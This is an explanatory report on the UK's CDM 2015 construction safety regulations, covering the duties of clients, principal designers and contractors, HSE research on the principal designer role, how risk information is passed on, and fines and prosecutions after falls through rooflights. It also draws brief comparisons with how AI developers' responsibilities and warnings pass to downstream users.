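A commercial client can pay others to do almost all of the work its duties involve, but it remains responsible for the result.

| Duty | Who can do the work | What the client still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements for managing the project | The principal designer or another adviser can help to draw them up | That they are suitable, stay suitable, and include enough time and money |
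| Pre-construction information | The principal designer helps to collect it and passes it on | That designers, contractors and bidders receive it |
| Construction phase plan | The principal contractor, or the only contractor | That it exists before construction begins |
| Health and safety file | The principal designer | That the principal designer prepares it, and that people who need it can see it |
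| Coordination of design and building work | The principal designer and the principal contractor | That it took reasonable steps to see that they complied |
| Notice to HSE | Anyone the client asks | That HSE receives it |

A client who hires a project manager still has these duties. Even if the manager runs every meeting and approves every invoice, the project is still being carried out for the client. Courts can punish clients in their own right, as one did in 2025. A client who sells the building can pass on the health and safety file, but must make sure the buyer understands what it is for.

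A general-purpose AI model has no obvious equivalent of this client. The developer usually pays for the model and sets the timetable itself, before any particular customer has decided what to use it for.

### A designer in control

The client's most important appointment, for anything that happens before building starts, is the principal designer. Regulation 11 requires the principal designer to plan, manage and monitor the pre-construction phase, and to coordinate health and safety during it. The aim is that the whole project, building work included, goes ahead without risks to health or safety so far as is reasonably practicable. In doing this, the principal designer must:

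- identify foreseeable risks to the people whom regulation 9 protects, and eliminate or control them so far as is reasonably practicable;
- ensure that all designers comply with regulation 9;
- ensure that everyone working on the pre-construction phase cooperates;
- help the client to provide the pre-construction information, and pass it on to designers and contractors;
- share relevant information with the principal contractor for as long as the appointment lasts.

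The second duty looks very demanding because the requirement to "ensure" that other designers comply has no explicit limit, whereas regulation 9 is limited to what is reasonably practicable. HSE's guidance applies the same limit to this duty anyway, presumably because regulation 11 presents it as part of the general one. The limit would matter if a structural engineer made a mistake that no reasonable check could have found. HSE expects the principal designer to make "appropriate checks", mostly through regular design meetings, and the engineer remains responsible for their own design.

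HSE's *Are you a principal designer?*, its current guidance on the role, explains that the principal designer must be a designer as the regulations define the term, but does not have to design anything on the project in question. An engineering consultancy can therefore coordinate the work while an architect does the drawing. (Since October 2023 the Building Regulations in England have had a separate "principal designer" with different duties.)

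The client must also make sure that the principal designer it appoints has control over the pre-construction phase. The regulations give the principal designer no power to stop a design or withhold a fee, so the control has to come from the contracts and the client's support. An engineer told the focus groups that their consultancy will not accept the role where "somebody else is designing", because it would be answering for work it did not control.

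The sports hall shows why the job needs someone who sees the whole design. Suppose the architect specifies rooflights that cannot bear a person's weight, but places the gutters where a cleaner can reach them from a platform on the ground. Nobody needs to walk on the roof, so the rooflights pose little risk. A ventilation engineer then puts an extractor fan in the middle of the roof, well away from the edge, with an access hatch and a rail around the fan. The engineer's drawing shows the rest of the roof as a plain surface, so the fan appears safe to service. But in the finished building, the shortest route from the hatch to the fan crosses three of the rooflights.

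Either designer could have asked what else was planned for the roof, and under HSE's guidance, designers should find out how their designs interact. But each can show that their own design was safe, and each may have finished before the other's drawing arrived. The principal designer has to compare the two designs while changes are still cheap. If the fan were moved to an outside wall within reach of the ground, nobody would need to go onto the roof. Stronger rooflights would also work, and moving the hatch would help. Different people would pay for each change, so someone with authority over both designers may have to choose which to make.

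Coordination work grows quickly with the number of designers. If *n* firms each design part of a building, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of designs could conflict, which is 3 pairs for three firms, 15 for six and 45 for ten. An AI model can likewise conflict with the software that another firm connects to it, even if each has passed its own tests.

The principal designer's job often continues after building starts, because design work does. If the appointment ends early, the health and safety file passes to the principal contractor, and HSE's guidance asks the principal designer to explain any risks that remain in the design. However, the regulations contain no rule about who then coordinates the remaining design work. *Performance Barriers for Coordination of Health and Safety during the Preconstruction Phase* (Ndekugri, Ankrah and Adaku, 2023), the second paper from the focus groups, suggests that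 the rule about passing on the file may encourage some clients to hire a principal designer only for the early stages.

### Two earlier coordinators

The principal designer is the third version of the role in Britain. CDM 1994 created the planning supervisor, CDM 2007 replaced it with the CDM co-ordinator, and CDM 2015 replaced that with the principal designer.

According to Ndekugri and colleagues, studies of the earlier regulations found very little real coordination during design. People produced paperwork mainly to protect themselves from liability, and reused documents from earlier projects without adapting them to the new risks. The summary does not separate the planning supervisor's failings from those of the CDM co-ordinator, but HSE had decided by 2007 that the planning supervisor role needed replacing, and renaming it did not solve the problem.

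The failings of the co-ordinator, the client's adviser on construction safety, are better documented. *HSE's Research Paper on the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015*, an article by two lawyers (Desbordes and Moore, 2023), reports that an independent evaluation in 2012 found that clients often appointed co-ordinators too late and gave them too few resources, and that co-ordinators were often poorly integrated into the project team. An adviser who joins after the architect has fixed the shape of the roof can comment on the rooflights but will struggle to get them changed. According to HSE, respondents to the evaluation still rated the benefits of CDM 2007 as a whole above its costs.

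HSE responded by giving the job to a member of the design team. In *The Principal Designer role*, a set of HSE slides, Bull explained that the new role should mirror that of the principal contractor, with one party coordinating design and another coordinating building. CMS's *The end of an independent CDM coordinator* reports that only 52 per cent of consultation respondents supported the change, and that some doubted whether designers had the "appetite" for the job. When HSE confirmed the change in September 2014, Out-Law (2014) wrote that a "rear-guard action" to save the co-ordinator had been lost.

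The case for an independent coordinator deserved more consideration. An architect who is also principal designer has to decide whether their own rooflights are acceptable, a conflict that a coordinator from outside the design team avoids. The conflict is sharper in design and build, where one contractor does both the design and the construction and may have to judge whether its own cost savings are safe. Some of the focus group evidence supports this concern. One designer said that clients often get a poor service when they buy the role together with other work, and Ndekugri and colleagues conclude that appearance and cost tend to take priority over safety.

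The counterargument is that independence is of little use to someone the designers can ignore, and the co-ordinator's record supports it. HSE was probably right to want coordination inside the design team, but a client that gives the role to a contractor with a strong interest in cutting costs should have someone else check the decisions.

The change has been less complete in practice than the regulations suggest. *CDM 20 20 vision* noted in 2021 that clients were appointing principal designers earlier, but still commonly chose a firm that was not actively involved in the design. Some of the evidence about principal designers since 2015 is therefore about firms that were still acting as outside advisers under the new title.

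### What HSE's 2023 study found

The largest study of the role is HSE's *Implementation of the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015* (2023), research report RR1198, which three independent consultants wrote for the regulator. They used 849 responses to an industry survey and evidence from 20 organisations. The survey listed 20 activities that a principal designer might be expected to carry out, and respondents reported 13 on average. In 14 per cent of projects the principal designer did all 20. Overall, the report found that compliance with the role's legal functions varied.

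According to Desbordes and Moore, clients had appointed 62 per cent of the principal designers by the concept design stage. They appointed another 27 per cent later, after the designers had made many of the important decisions. The principal designers were mostly small businesses, often self-employed people or firms with fewer than ten staff, and more of them worked in health and safety than in design.

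| What respondents reported about the principal designer | Share |
|---|---|
| Liaised with the principal contractor | 89% |
| Collated the pre-construction information | 88% |
| Had a process for identifying what belonged in the health and safety file | 78% |
| Worked with designers to reduce risks | 69% |
| Held design review meetings | 66% |
| Obtained the details of temporary works designers | 50% |
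| Obtained the further information that temporary works designers needed | 39% |
| Worked with temporary works designers to reduce risks | 38% |

Temporary works are the props, scaffolds and moulds that support a structure or give access to it during construction. A specialist often designs them. They are an obvious case in which two safe designs can be unsafe together, because the engineer's roof frame may be stable only once complete, and until then its safety depends on props that somebody else designed. Temporary works designers have the same regulation 9 duties as other designers, and the principal designer has to coordinate them too. Yet only 38 per cent of respondents agreed that the principal designer had worked with these designers to reduce risks. Desbordes and Moore add that HSE tends to focus on temporary works when it takes enforcement action.

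These percentages come from people who volunteered to take part, so they may not represent the industry as a whole. BDC Magazine's *New construction industry research to broaden understanding* (2021) carried the invitation, which was open to anyone who had been a principal designer, held another role under the regulations, or worked on a project with a principal designer. A random sample of 849 people would make the 62 per cent accurate to within about three percentage points either way, but a large number of volunteers does not correct for the people who did not respond. Someone who answers a survey about principal designers has at least heard of them, which may not be true of a builder on a small site. The figures may therefore overstate how well the role is working, although people with a grievance also answer surveys.

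The survey also recorded opinions rather than measuring competence. Nearly three quarters of respondents agreed that the principal designer understood the job, but nobody tested the principal designers, and some respondents were judging their own work. The average of 13 activities gives all 20 equal weight, although a simple project may not need every one, and a principal designer who skips one vital check could still score 19. The survey did not compare accident rates on projects with good and bad coordination. The temporary works result is more persuasive than the rest because the same people answered much more favourably about other designers, and general optimism or pessimism would have affected both answers.

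Of the respondents, 51 per cent rated the principal designer role's value to future projects as high and 21 per cent as moderate to high. In a separate survey reported by Construction Management, however, only 7 per cent chose the principal designer's coordination of other designers or subcontractors as one of three aspects of CDM 2015 that were working well, the lowest score of any option. HSE's 2026 review kept the regulations as they are, although the role was its most significant area of concern, according to IIRSM's *CDM a decade on*.

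### Why coordination stays weak

The focus groups help explain the survey results. Some participants described clients who appoint a principal designer only to meet the legal requirement and then provide too little time and money. Others had worked under project managers who controlled access to the client and did not value the principal designer's role. A designer complained that principal designers collect the information and prepare the file but rarely challenge a design. Ndekugri and colleagues attribute much of this to an imbalance of power, because a principal designer who knows less than the lead designer, or has less access to the client than the project manager, will find it hard to insist on anything.

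Participants also said that architects avoid the job, particularly in design and build projects, where the contractor may later change the design to save money. Jolly (2023), in *Navigating the Building Safety Act's position of Principal Designer*, quotes a similar finding from RR1198, that designers and architects "did not want to take on the PD role". But only one of the 89 people in the focus groups gave their profession as architect, while 58 were health and safety practitioners. The complaint may well be fair, but it came mostly from people who compete with architects for the work. HSE inspectors and staff also took an active part in every session, which may have discouraged participants from describing their own failings.

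Insurance is a further obstacle. Some design firms said their insurers would not cover them as principal designers, and Ndekugri and colleagues use a 2021 High Court case, *Multiplex v Bathgate*, to explain why. A subcontractor on a large project needed a slipform rig, a moving mould for casting concrete. One consultant designed it and another firm checked the design for £3,978. The design was defective, and Multiplex, the main contractor, had to replace the rig at considerable cost. By then the subcontractor was in administration, the designer had no insurance and the checker was in liquidation, so Multiplex pursued the checker's insurer. The court held that the checker owed Multiplex no duty of care, and the insurer did not have to pay on that basis. Insurers can still see from the case that a firm paid a small fee to look at other people's designs might face a very large claim.

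The fee is a problem on small projects. One principal designer told the researchers about losing work from smaller clients as soon as those clients heard what the job involved and how much it would cost.

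## Contractors' duties and the information they depend on

Other people choose the rooflights, the gutter positions and the opening date before a roofer starts work on the school's sports hall, but the roofer's employer still has to make the job safe. Regulations 12 to 15 of *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* set out how the firms on site must do this, and what the client and the designers have to tell them first.

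### The principal contractor's site

The principal contractor has a similar role during building work to the principal designer's role during design. Regulation 13 requires it to plan, manage and monitor the construction phase and to coordinate health and safety, so that the work goes ahead without risks so far as is reasonably practicable. It must get the contractors to cooperate, including successive contractors who may never meet. If temporary bracing is still holding up part of the sports hall's frame when the steel erectors leave, the roofers who arrive a week later need to know which braces not to remove.

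The principal contractor must apply the general principles of prevention when it decides which jobs can overlap and how long each one needs. People are tempted to take risks when a job falls behind. HSE's *Company and director sentenced after worker fell 15 feet* describes a Hampshire firm that cut corners to speed up a slow roof repair. A 29-year-old subcontractor fell through a fragile skylight, and the firm carried on with the job the next day.

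Some duties are not limited to what is "reasonably practicable". The principal contractor must ensure that there is a suitable site induction, that workers have toilets, washing facilities and other basic amenities throughout the job, and that someone takes "the necessary steps" to keep unauthorised people out. The Health and Safety Executive softens this last duty to "reasonable steps" in its guidance, but also says that sites near schools need special consideration. A builder who left a gap in the fence at the sports hall would therefore be unwise to rely on the softer wording.

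HSE does not expect a principal contractor to supervise other contractors' work in detail, but hiring a subcontractor does not end the duty to monitor. JLM Solutions subcontracted a joiner, Adam Kirkpatrick, to build the timber frame for a new roof on a house in Altrincham. He fell through an unsecured skylight opening and suffered a complete spinal cord injury. The only other person on site was his son. According to HSE's *Construction company fined after joiner suffers life-changing injuries in skylight fall* (2026), the principal contractor had failed to plan, manage and monitor the roof work properly.

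### Each contractor's own workers

Regulation 15 requires every contractor, including subcontractors and self-employed tradespeople, to plan, manage and monitor the work under its own control, so two firms can be at fault for the same accident. James Cranswick, a scaffolder, was putting up temporary edge protection on a warehouse in Keighley when he stepped on a skylight and fell more than six metres. HSE's *CCTV footage captures harrowing moment worker falls through roof* (2026) reports that the skylights were almost invisible and that he did not know any part of the roof was fragile. Magistrates fined the scaffolding company £26,000 for breaching regulation 15 and the principal contractor, STM360, £53,300 for breaching regulation 13.

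A contractor must give each worker under its control appropriate supervision, instructions and information. The information must include:

- a site induction, if the principal contractor has not given one;
- what to do in serious and imminent danger;
- the risks that the contractor's own risk assessment has identified;
- risks from other contractors' work that it ought reasonably to know about.

Because of the last item, a ventilation firm cannot excuse itself by saying that the rooflights were the roofers' business.

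But warning people about a danger is often not enough. HRreview's *Vending machine firm fined after employee falls through roof* describes how Paragon International knew its rooflights were fragile but only told a worker to try to avoid them, and he fell through one. The company pleaded guilty under two sets of safety regulations other than CDM, which also require employers to do more than give a warning.

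A contractor must not put anyone to work on a site unless they have the skills, knowledge, training and experience for the task, or are still acquiring them. This exception allows contractors to train apprentices. HSE expects closer supervision for people who are young or new to the work, and warns contractors not to rely on an industry certification card alone.

When a project has more than one contractor, each must follow the relevant parts of the safety plan and "any directions" from the principal contractor or principal designer. HSE takes this to mean directions about health and safety. A direction does not cancel the contractor's own duty, so a roofing firm that obeyed an order to start before the safety nets arrived could still be in breach. Oddly, no equivalent rule requires designers to follow the principal designer's directions.

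### Consulting workers

Roofers often know things that the drawings do not show, such as which panels cannot be seen under a light frost. Regulation 14 requires the principal contractor to consult workers or their representatives in good time about anything on the project that may affect their health, safety or welfare, unless their employer has already done so. The principal contractor must also arrange for workers to help develop safety measures and check whether they work. HSE says that consulting means listening to workers before deciding, and suggests a meeting at the start of the day.

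Workers can also inspect and copy the principal contractor's information about health, safety and welfare on the site, with exceptions for matters such as national security, personal information and legal proceedings. The contractor can also withhold information that would seriously damage a business, but only if the damage would come from something other than the information's effect on health, safety or welfare. A firm therefore probably could not withhold a roof survey on the grounds that workers who read it might refuse to work on the roof.

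### When there is only one contractor

A project with a single contractor needs no principal designer or principal contractor. The contractor draws up the safety plan before setting up the site, and the client must supply the site information without a principal designer's help. The duty to consult workers under regulation 14 does not apply, because it covers only principal contractors, but other laws require employers to consult their employees.

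Projects with only one contractor are less common than they might seem, because a subcontractor counts as a contractor. If a builder brings in a self-employed electrician, the project has two contractors.

The single contractor does not have to produce a health and safety file either. Suppose one roofing firm, using only its own staff, replaces the sports hall's rooflights in year four. The client must ensure that the file from a project is revised "as appropriate to incorporate any relevant new information", which might cover the original file. However, HSE describes updating only as a task for the principal designer or principal contractor during a project. This job has neither, so it is unclear whether anyone has to record the new rooflights, though it would be sensible for the owner to do so.

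### Duties that everyone shares

Regulation 8 sets general duties that apply throughout a project. Designers and contractors must not accept an appointment unless they are competent to carry it out. The wording makes no exception for honest mistakes, so a firm that sincerely overrates itself still breaks this rule. Whoever appoints the firm only has to take reasonable steps to check its competence. If a roofing firm exaggerates its experience to a school that is hiring it, and the school makes proper enquiries, only the firm is in breach.

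Duty holders must also cooperate with other people on the same site or an adjoining one, as far as those people need it to carry out their own duties. For example, two builders on neighbouring plots would have to agree on how to keep their cranes apart.

Anyone working under someone else's control must report anything they know of that is likely to endanger themselves or others. An apprentice who notices a cracked rooflight has to tell the supervisor, but does not have to go looking for cracks. HSE says the person in charge should encourage workers to stop work when they see a dangerous condition.

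Finally, any information or instruction that the regulations require must be comprehensible and provided as soon as is practicable. CIC's *CDM 2015* (2019), a report by construction's professional institutions, calls this perhaps the most significant part of regulation 8. HSE recommends simple, clear English, other languages where appropriate, and photographs or diagrams. A roofing firm would probably breach both requirements if it emailed its crew forty pages of English the night before they started, particularly if some of them read only Romanian.

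### One rooflight, from the drawing to year ten

Falls from height caused about a quarter of all worker deaths in Great Britain in 2025/26, according to HSE's *Construction company fined £60,000 after worker seriously injured*. The sports hall's rooflights are therefore a fair test of how well these duties work together.

Suppose the architect decided that designing out the fragile panels was not reasonably practicable. That would be hard to defend, since CITB's *Industry guidance for Principal designers* (2015) puts fragile rooflights on its "red list" of things to eliminate where possible. If the panels stay, a warning about them has to pass through a series of documents. In this example, the school sells the hall in year six, and the new owner orders a gutter repair in year ten.

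| Document or step | Who must pass it on, and to whom | When | What it should cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-construction information | The client, with the principal designer's help, to every designer and contractor it appoints or is considering | As soon as is practicable, and in time for bidders to price the job | Who goes onto the roof and why; later, where the fragile panels will be |
| Note on the drawing | The designer, to the principal designer, and with the design to the client, other designers and contractors | With the design, and well before building starts | Which panels cannot bear a person, and the safe route past them |
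| Construction phase plan | The principal contractor, using information from the principal designer, to the contractors | Before setting up the site, with updates as the work changes | Nets under the panels, covers over them, and who may go onto the roof |
| Worker's briefing | The principal contractor and the worker's own contractor, to the worker | Before the work begins | The panels themselves, on the roof or in a photograph, and where to walk |
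| Health and safety file | The principal designer, to the client, using information from designers and the principal contractor | Started during design and handed over at the end of the project | The panels as built, the loads the roof can take, and safe access |
| Sale of the hall | The school, to the new owner | When the school gives up its interest | The file, and an explanation of what it is for |
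| Gutter repair | The new owner, to the maintenance firm, which briefs its workers | Before the firm prices the job, and again before anyone climbs up | The relevant pages of the file |

The client often has information that the designers need. For example, the caretaker might climb onto the old gym roof every fortnight to fetch footballs. No drawing would show this, yet it would greatly strengthen the case for panels that can bear a person's weight. CITB suggests getting information from the client's maintenance staff. The pre-construction information must also be expanded as the design develops, because it has to cover hazards that the designers create.

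The warning also has to change from one document to the next. The builders take their nets with them when they leave, so a file copied from the construction phase plan would describe precautions that no longer exist. HSE says the file should leave out the plan. The plan itself should leave out generic risk assessments, detailed method statements and records of how people reached their decisions.

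The last row of the table has a gap. Repairing a gutter is construction work, so the new owner must give the maintenance firm the relevant information. Sweeping leaves out of the gutter by hand probably isn't construction work, because the definition specifically includes cleaning only where it involves high pressure or corrosive or toxic substances. Regulation 9 required the architect to think about that cleaner, but regulation 4 does not require the owner to send the cleaner the warning. The owner must keep the file available to anyone who needs it to comply with the law, so the cleaner's employer has to know that the file exists and ask for it. The maintenance firm and the cleaner's employer both still have general duties under the 1974 Act.

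### Why designers should report only some risks

HSE tells designers to pass on information about "significant" risks, meaning those that are not obvious, are out of the ordinary, or would be difficult to manage. These are not necessarily the greatest risks. For example, designers do not need to tell roofers that they could fall off a roof, because roofers already know this.

In CIC's report, the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) complains that attempts to list every risk had buried the "big ticket items" in huge registers of mostly generic text. It prefers notes on drawings, supported by short lists of the main risks and who is dealing with them. This is a good argument, although architects have an obvious interest in writing less. HSE also warns that unnecessary information can obscure the key messages.

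It is hard to decide who must find a risk obvious. The 2007 definition referred to risks that were not obvious "to a competent contractor or other designers", and the 2015 version dropped those words. A roofer would look for fragile panels, but a ventilation fitter might not, and a caretaker retrieving a football almost certainly would not. The inspector in the Keighley case said that the dangers of fragile surfaces are well known, yet Cranswick did not know that there were any on that roof. The designer therefore needs to report where the panels are.

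Designers also have a legal reason to write too much, because in a prosecution they may have to prove that a safer option was not reasonably practicable. AHMM, a large architectural practice, says in CIC's report that clients need to pay for the time this documentation takes. A designer can keep most of its reasoning in its own records and send the contractor the warning.

### Where the warning gets lost

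Even a well-written warning has a long way to travel. Between the architect and the worker repairing the gutter, it passes to the principal designer, the school, the new owner and the maintenance firm before it reaches the worker. That makes five handovers. If each one succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance that the warning arrives is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

At 99 per cent reliability, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since one bad file can spoil several handovers and an alert worker may spot the panels without help. But they are a good reason to put instructions last in the order of prevention. An AI developer's warning about its model also passes through the firm that builds the model into a product, and often through the firm that buys the product.

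The warning may come too late for the roofing firm to price the precautions. IIRSM reports that many clients appoint the principal designer immediately before construction. By then the firm has probably set its price, and if nobody mentioned the rooflights, it may not have included the cost of nets. Warnings also fail to reach the people doing the work. Steven Carmody, a director of the design consultancy SCP, says in CIC's report that contractors' site staff do not get enough information or briefings about the key risks. He is only one designer describing other firms' failings, but the Keighley case is consistent with his complaint.

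Generic text can make a late or missing warning hard to notice. A line such as "falls from height: take suitable precautions" applies to every roof, so anyone checking the paperwork can tick the box for falls even though the line leaves out where the rooflights are, which the roofer needs to know. HSE's 2026 review found that copied text and excessive paperwork were still common.

If the principal designer leaves before the project ends, the health and safety file passes to the principal contractor. This rule makes no separate provision for a client who appoints a replacement, and if the change happens early in the design, there may be no principal contractor yet. The replacement has to keep the file up to date, so the duty to cooperate suggests that the outgoing principal designer should hand it over directly. A careful client would require this in the contract.

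The departing principal designer also knows things that may not be in the file. Suppose they persuaded the ventilation engineer to move the extractor fan from the roof to an outside wall, because the route to the fan crossed the rooflights. The drawings now show the fan on the wall, but not why it was moved. Seven months into the job, the builders find that a steel beam blocks the duct, and the ventilation contractor proposes putting the fan back on the roof.

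The contractor becomes a designer for that change. The principal contractor must share relevant information with the principal designer, and CITB expects the principal designer to consider how changes will affect later maintenance. But the replacement principal designer has never heard about the route across the rooflights, and the roof is a normal place for a fan. One sentence on the original drawing could have prevented the mistake, which is why CITB asks designers to pass on their key assumptions as well as the risks. If nobody corrects the drawings, the file will still show the fan on the wall, and a firm that comes to service it in year ten may plan a job without roof access.

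Files are often poor for more ordinary reasons. Carmody says that contractors are reluctant to finish the paperwork at the end of a contract. CITB advises principal designers to gather the information during construction, because some of it may be difficult to get afterwards. Excessive paperwork is also common. IIRSM reports complaints about disproportionately large files and documents scattered across different systems, a problem that the later digital "golden thread" record is meant to address.

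The file can also get lost when the school sells the hall. The new owner's solicitor may receive it with hundreds of other documents, and the site manager who orders the gutter repair four years later may have had nothing to do with the sale. A sign at the roof hatch and a painted line around each rooflight would warn a worker whose employer had never opened the file. Strong mesh over the panels would protect a worker who missed the sign.

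## How the duties are enforced and who is prosecuted

HSE can enforce the duties before anyone is hurt. Its inspectors can visit a site without warning, and if they find a breach they can give advice, serve a notice or start a prosecution. An improvement notice orders a duty holder to fix a breach by a deadline, while a prohibition notice stops dangerous work until the danger has been dealt with. Ignoring either notice is a separate crime.

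Carey (2025), in *Construction companies prosecuted on safety failings*, describes the prosecution of Glovers Court Ltd, which was converting a former warehouse in Preston into flats, some of them already occupied. In May 2023 the fire service found problems so serious that the residents had to leave. An HSE inspector then found that the site had no fire detection and no way of raising the alarm. The inspector served a prohibition notice to stop the work and an improvement notice requiring a fire management plan, but found on visits in June and November that the company had ignored both and carried on building. In 2025 magistrates fined the company £165,000 for ignoring the notices and for breaching the duties of a principal designer and a principal contractor.

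Notices are far more common than prosecutions. HSE issued about 4,400 notices and completed 246 prosecutions across all industries in 2024/25. Both figures were higher in earlier years, with about 7,000 notices the year before, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, and 361 prosecutions in 2018/19, according to British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*. Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) gives the latest annual figure as 250 prosecutions, with £34.5 million in fines.

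### How a court sets the fine

The fine for an organisation that breaches CDM 2015 has no upper limit. Courts in England and Wales follow the Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* guideline (2015), which has applied since February 2016. Under this guideline the offence is creating a risk, so the prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was hurt.

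The court first assesses the organisation's culpability. It is very high if the breach was deliberate, and high if the organisation fell far short of the proper standard, for example by ignoring warnings or changing nothing after an earlier incident. It is low if the failing was minor and isolated, and medium if the failing was between low and high.

The court then puts the harm risked into one of four categories, according to how bad the harm could have been and how likely it was. A high likelihood of death is category 1, a medium likelihood is category 2 and a low likelihood is category 3. Less serious injuries start lower down. The starting point for the fine depends on culpability, harm category and annual turnover. These are the starting points for medium culpability:

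| Annual turnover | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £2 million | £100,000 | £30,000 | £14,000 | £6,000 |
| £2 million to £10 million | £160,000 | £54,000 | £24,000 | £12,000 |
| £10 million to £50 million | £540,000 | £240,000 | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| £50 million and over | £1,300,000 | £600,000 | £300,000 | £130,000 |

The court must consider a higher fine if the breach exposed several people to the risk or was a significant cause of actual harm. A cause is significant if its contribution was more than trivial. An architect whose drawing contributed to an accident can therefore be fined more, even if a careless builder was the main cause.

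The Court of Appeal's *LFH Moonfleet Manor Limited v R* (2025) illustrates the method. In 2019 a hotel in Weymouth was having its roof replaced, and guests going to the swimming pool still used a path beside the scaffolding. The scaffolders and the site manager warned the hotel about the path. The hotel agreed to other routes only while the scaffold was going up, because it didn't want to inconvenience guests. In June a slate weighing about 1.5 kilograms fell from the roof and fractured a three-year-old girl's skull.

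The judge found medium culpability, balancing the ignored warnings against factors in the hotel's favour. Death was a possible result and harm was highly likely, which put the offence in harm category 1. For a company with an average turnover of £2.3 million, that gave a starting point of £160,000. The judge increased this because the breach had caused a serious injury, took account of the hotel's clean record, and set the fine at £200,000. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine, although the company had made an operating loss in two of the previous three years.

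The jury had convicted the hotel under section 3 of the 1974 Act, the general duty to protect people other than employees, but acquitted it of breaching its duties as a client under CDM 2015. The appeal judges thought the jury might have accepted that appointing a principal designer and a principal contractor was a suitable arrangement. The hotel breached section 3 by ignoring what the designer and contractor told it.

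A court must also check that the fine is proportionate to the organisation's finances, and should normally add any money the organisation saved by breaking the law. A fine that puts the offender out of business may be acceptable in a bad case. The court applies any reduction for pleading guilty afterwards.

### When individuals are liable

Section 37 of the 1974 Act makes a director guilty of the company's offence only if the director consented to it or connived in it, or if it happened because of the director's neglect. Vasilis Paraskeva, the director of VNP Constructions, pleaded guilty on this basis after his company breached CDM 2015 and twice failed to comply with a prohibition notice. HSE's *Director and company fined after failing to comply with enforcement notices* (2026) records a fine of £7,200 for the company and £10,800 for him.

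Directors can also go to prison. In 2026 James Harper received a six-month suspended sentence under section 37 after a worker suffered severe injuries, according to the news site HSE Network (2026). A Manchester property developer went to prison for eight months in 2018 over a partial collapse that injured nobody.

Prosecutors do not need section 37 if the individual is the duty holder. Moses Meisels was the client for work to enlarge a synagogue in Hackney, where police found a worker's body in December 2018. The man had died of natural causes, but his death led to four inspections over the next five months. Inspectors found people working on the roof outside the scaffold's barriers and large unprotected holes above the basement (HSE, *Construction client sentenced after worker found dead on site*). Meisels had repeatedly ignored warnings. He pleaded guilty to breaching CDM 2015 by putting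 the other people on the site at risk, and received a 12-week suspended sentence (Gordons, *Construction client sentenced after the death of a worker on site*, November 2025).

### What an injured person can claim

A fine goes to the state, so an injured person has to bring a separate civil claim for compensation. Section 69 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* made this harder from 1 October 2013. Before then, a person harmed by a breach of health and safety regulations could sue for the breach itself unless the regulations excluded such claims. According to the Act's official notes, a person can now sue for the breach only if regulations expressly allow it. CDM 2015 does not create a right to sue.

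The man who fell through the sports hall's rooflight therefore cannot win compensation from the architect just by showing a breach of regulation 9. He would have to prove negligence: that the architect owed him a duty of care and carelessly caused his injury. LexisNexis' *Occupational disease* notes that the regulations remain relevant, and they could help him show what a careful architect would have done. But he does not have the advantage that section 40 gives a prosecutor, because the architect does not have to prove in a negligence claim that a stronger rooflight was not reasonably practicable.

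### The fall at Bridgwater

The best-known prosecution of a designer concerns a roof much like the one in HSE's air-conditioning example. Oxford Architects Partnership was lead architect for the Exchange, a conference centre in Bridgwater, Somerset. The practice's risk assessment dated from 2003, and in 2004 a design change moved the air-conditioning plant onto a flat roof. The solicitor John Malins, who reviewed the judgment for Building magazine, reports that the practice did not revise its assessment.

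The plant was on a platform that engineers reached by a ladder. *Building* reported that the foot of the ladder was next to the edge of the roof, which had only a low parapet. The centre was already in use when staff reported a fault with the air conditioning, according to Cedrec's *Architects and construction firm fined* (2010). On 26 January 2005 David Cairns, a 64-year-old engineer, went up to repair it. He fell from the ladder and over the edge of the roof, dropping nine metres to the ground, and died.

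StayLegal's *Architects and construction firm fined after worker falls nine metres* (2010) dates the sentencing at Bristol Crown Court to 29 July 2010, five and a half years later. The architects pleaded guilty to breaching regulations 13 and 14 of CDM 1994. The court fined them £120,000 and ordered them to pay £60,000 in costs. The main contractor, Express Park Construction Company, pleaded guilty under section 3 of the 1974 Act to failing to manage its subcontractors safely. The Construction Index gives the company's fine as £75,000, with £68,000 in costs.

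According to Malins, the court connected the design to the death because putting the plant on the roof meant that people would have to go up there to maintain it. Falls from height were a well-known danger, and the prosecution argued that the architects should have been aware of it. The judge decided that guard rails or other edge protection would have prevented the accident, and that the architects should have specified them when the design changed. The court also agreed that the architects had been best placed to deal with the risk.

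The practice argued that it could not reasonably have known about the danger because nobody had asked it to review the roof. The prosecution replied that designers must keep their risk assessments up to date whether or not anyone tells them to, and the court did not accept the practice's argument.

Because both firms pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether the drawing caused the death. The judge's reasoning affected the size of the fine, and a sentencing decision does not bind other courts. Malins read the larger fine as a finding that the designer bore more of the responsibility. That is probably right, but the firms committed different offences and the judge took the architects' finances into account, so the £45,000 difference is a poor measure of blame.

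The same facts would be at least as serious under CDM 2015. Moving plant onto a roof modifies the design, so regulation 9 would require whoever made the change to reconsider access. It is less clear what an architect must do after learning that someone else made the change, although the duty to cooperate would be a good reason to raise the issue.

### Other cases about design

Neil Vesma's case was much less serious, and his prosecution was rather harsh. He designed a factory extension in the Forest of Dean, where bricklayers complained of severe back pain after building a wall from blocks that weighed 36 kilograms each. Guidance suggested a maximum of 20 kilograms. Building magazine reported that the contractor and his quantity surveyor had chosen the heavy blocks, and that Vesma had intended lighter ones but had not specified a weight. He pleaded guilty, and in 2004 magistrates fined him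 £500 and ordered him to take a safety course. HSE did not prosecute the contractor. Under CDM 2015, the two men who chose the blocks could well count as designers too.

Two prosecutions over timber frames were brought although no accident had happened. In one, an HSE inspector on a routine inspection in Hemlington, near Middlesbrough, found a timber-framed building going up so close to an occupied care home that a fire in the exposed frame could have spread to it. The architects, Mario Minchella Ltd, had not warned the builders of this risk. RHSS Ltd's *Architects fined for safety failings in care home construction* reports that the architects could have specified fire-resistant timber or had each floor clad before the next one went up. They were fined £1,500 for two breaches of CDM 2007.

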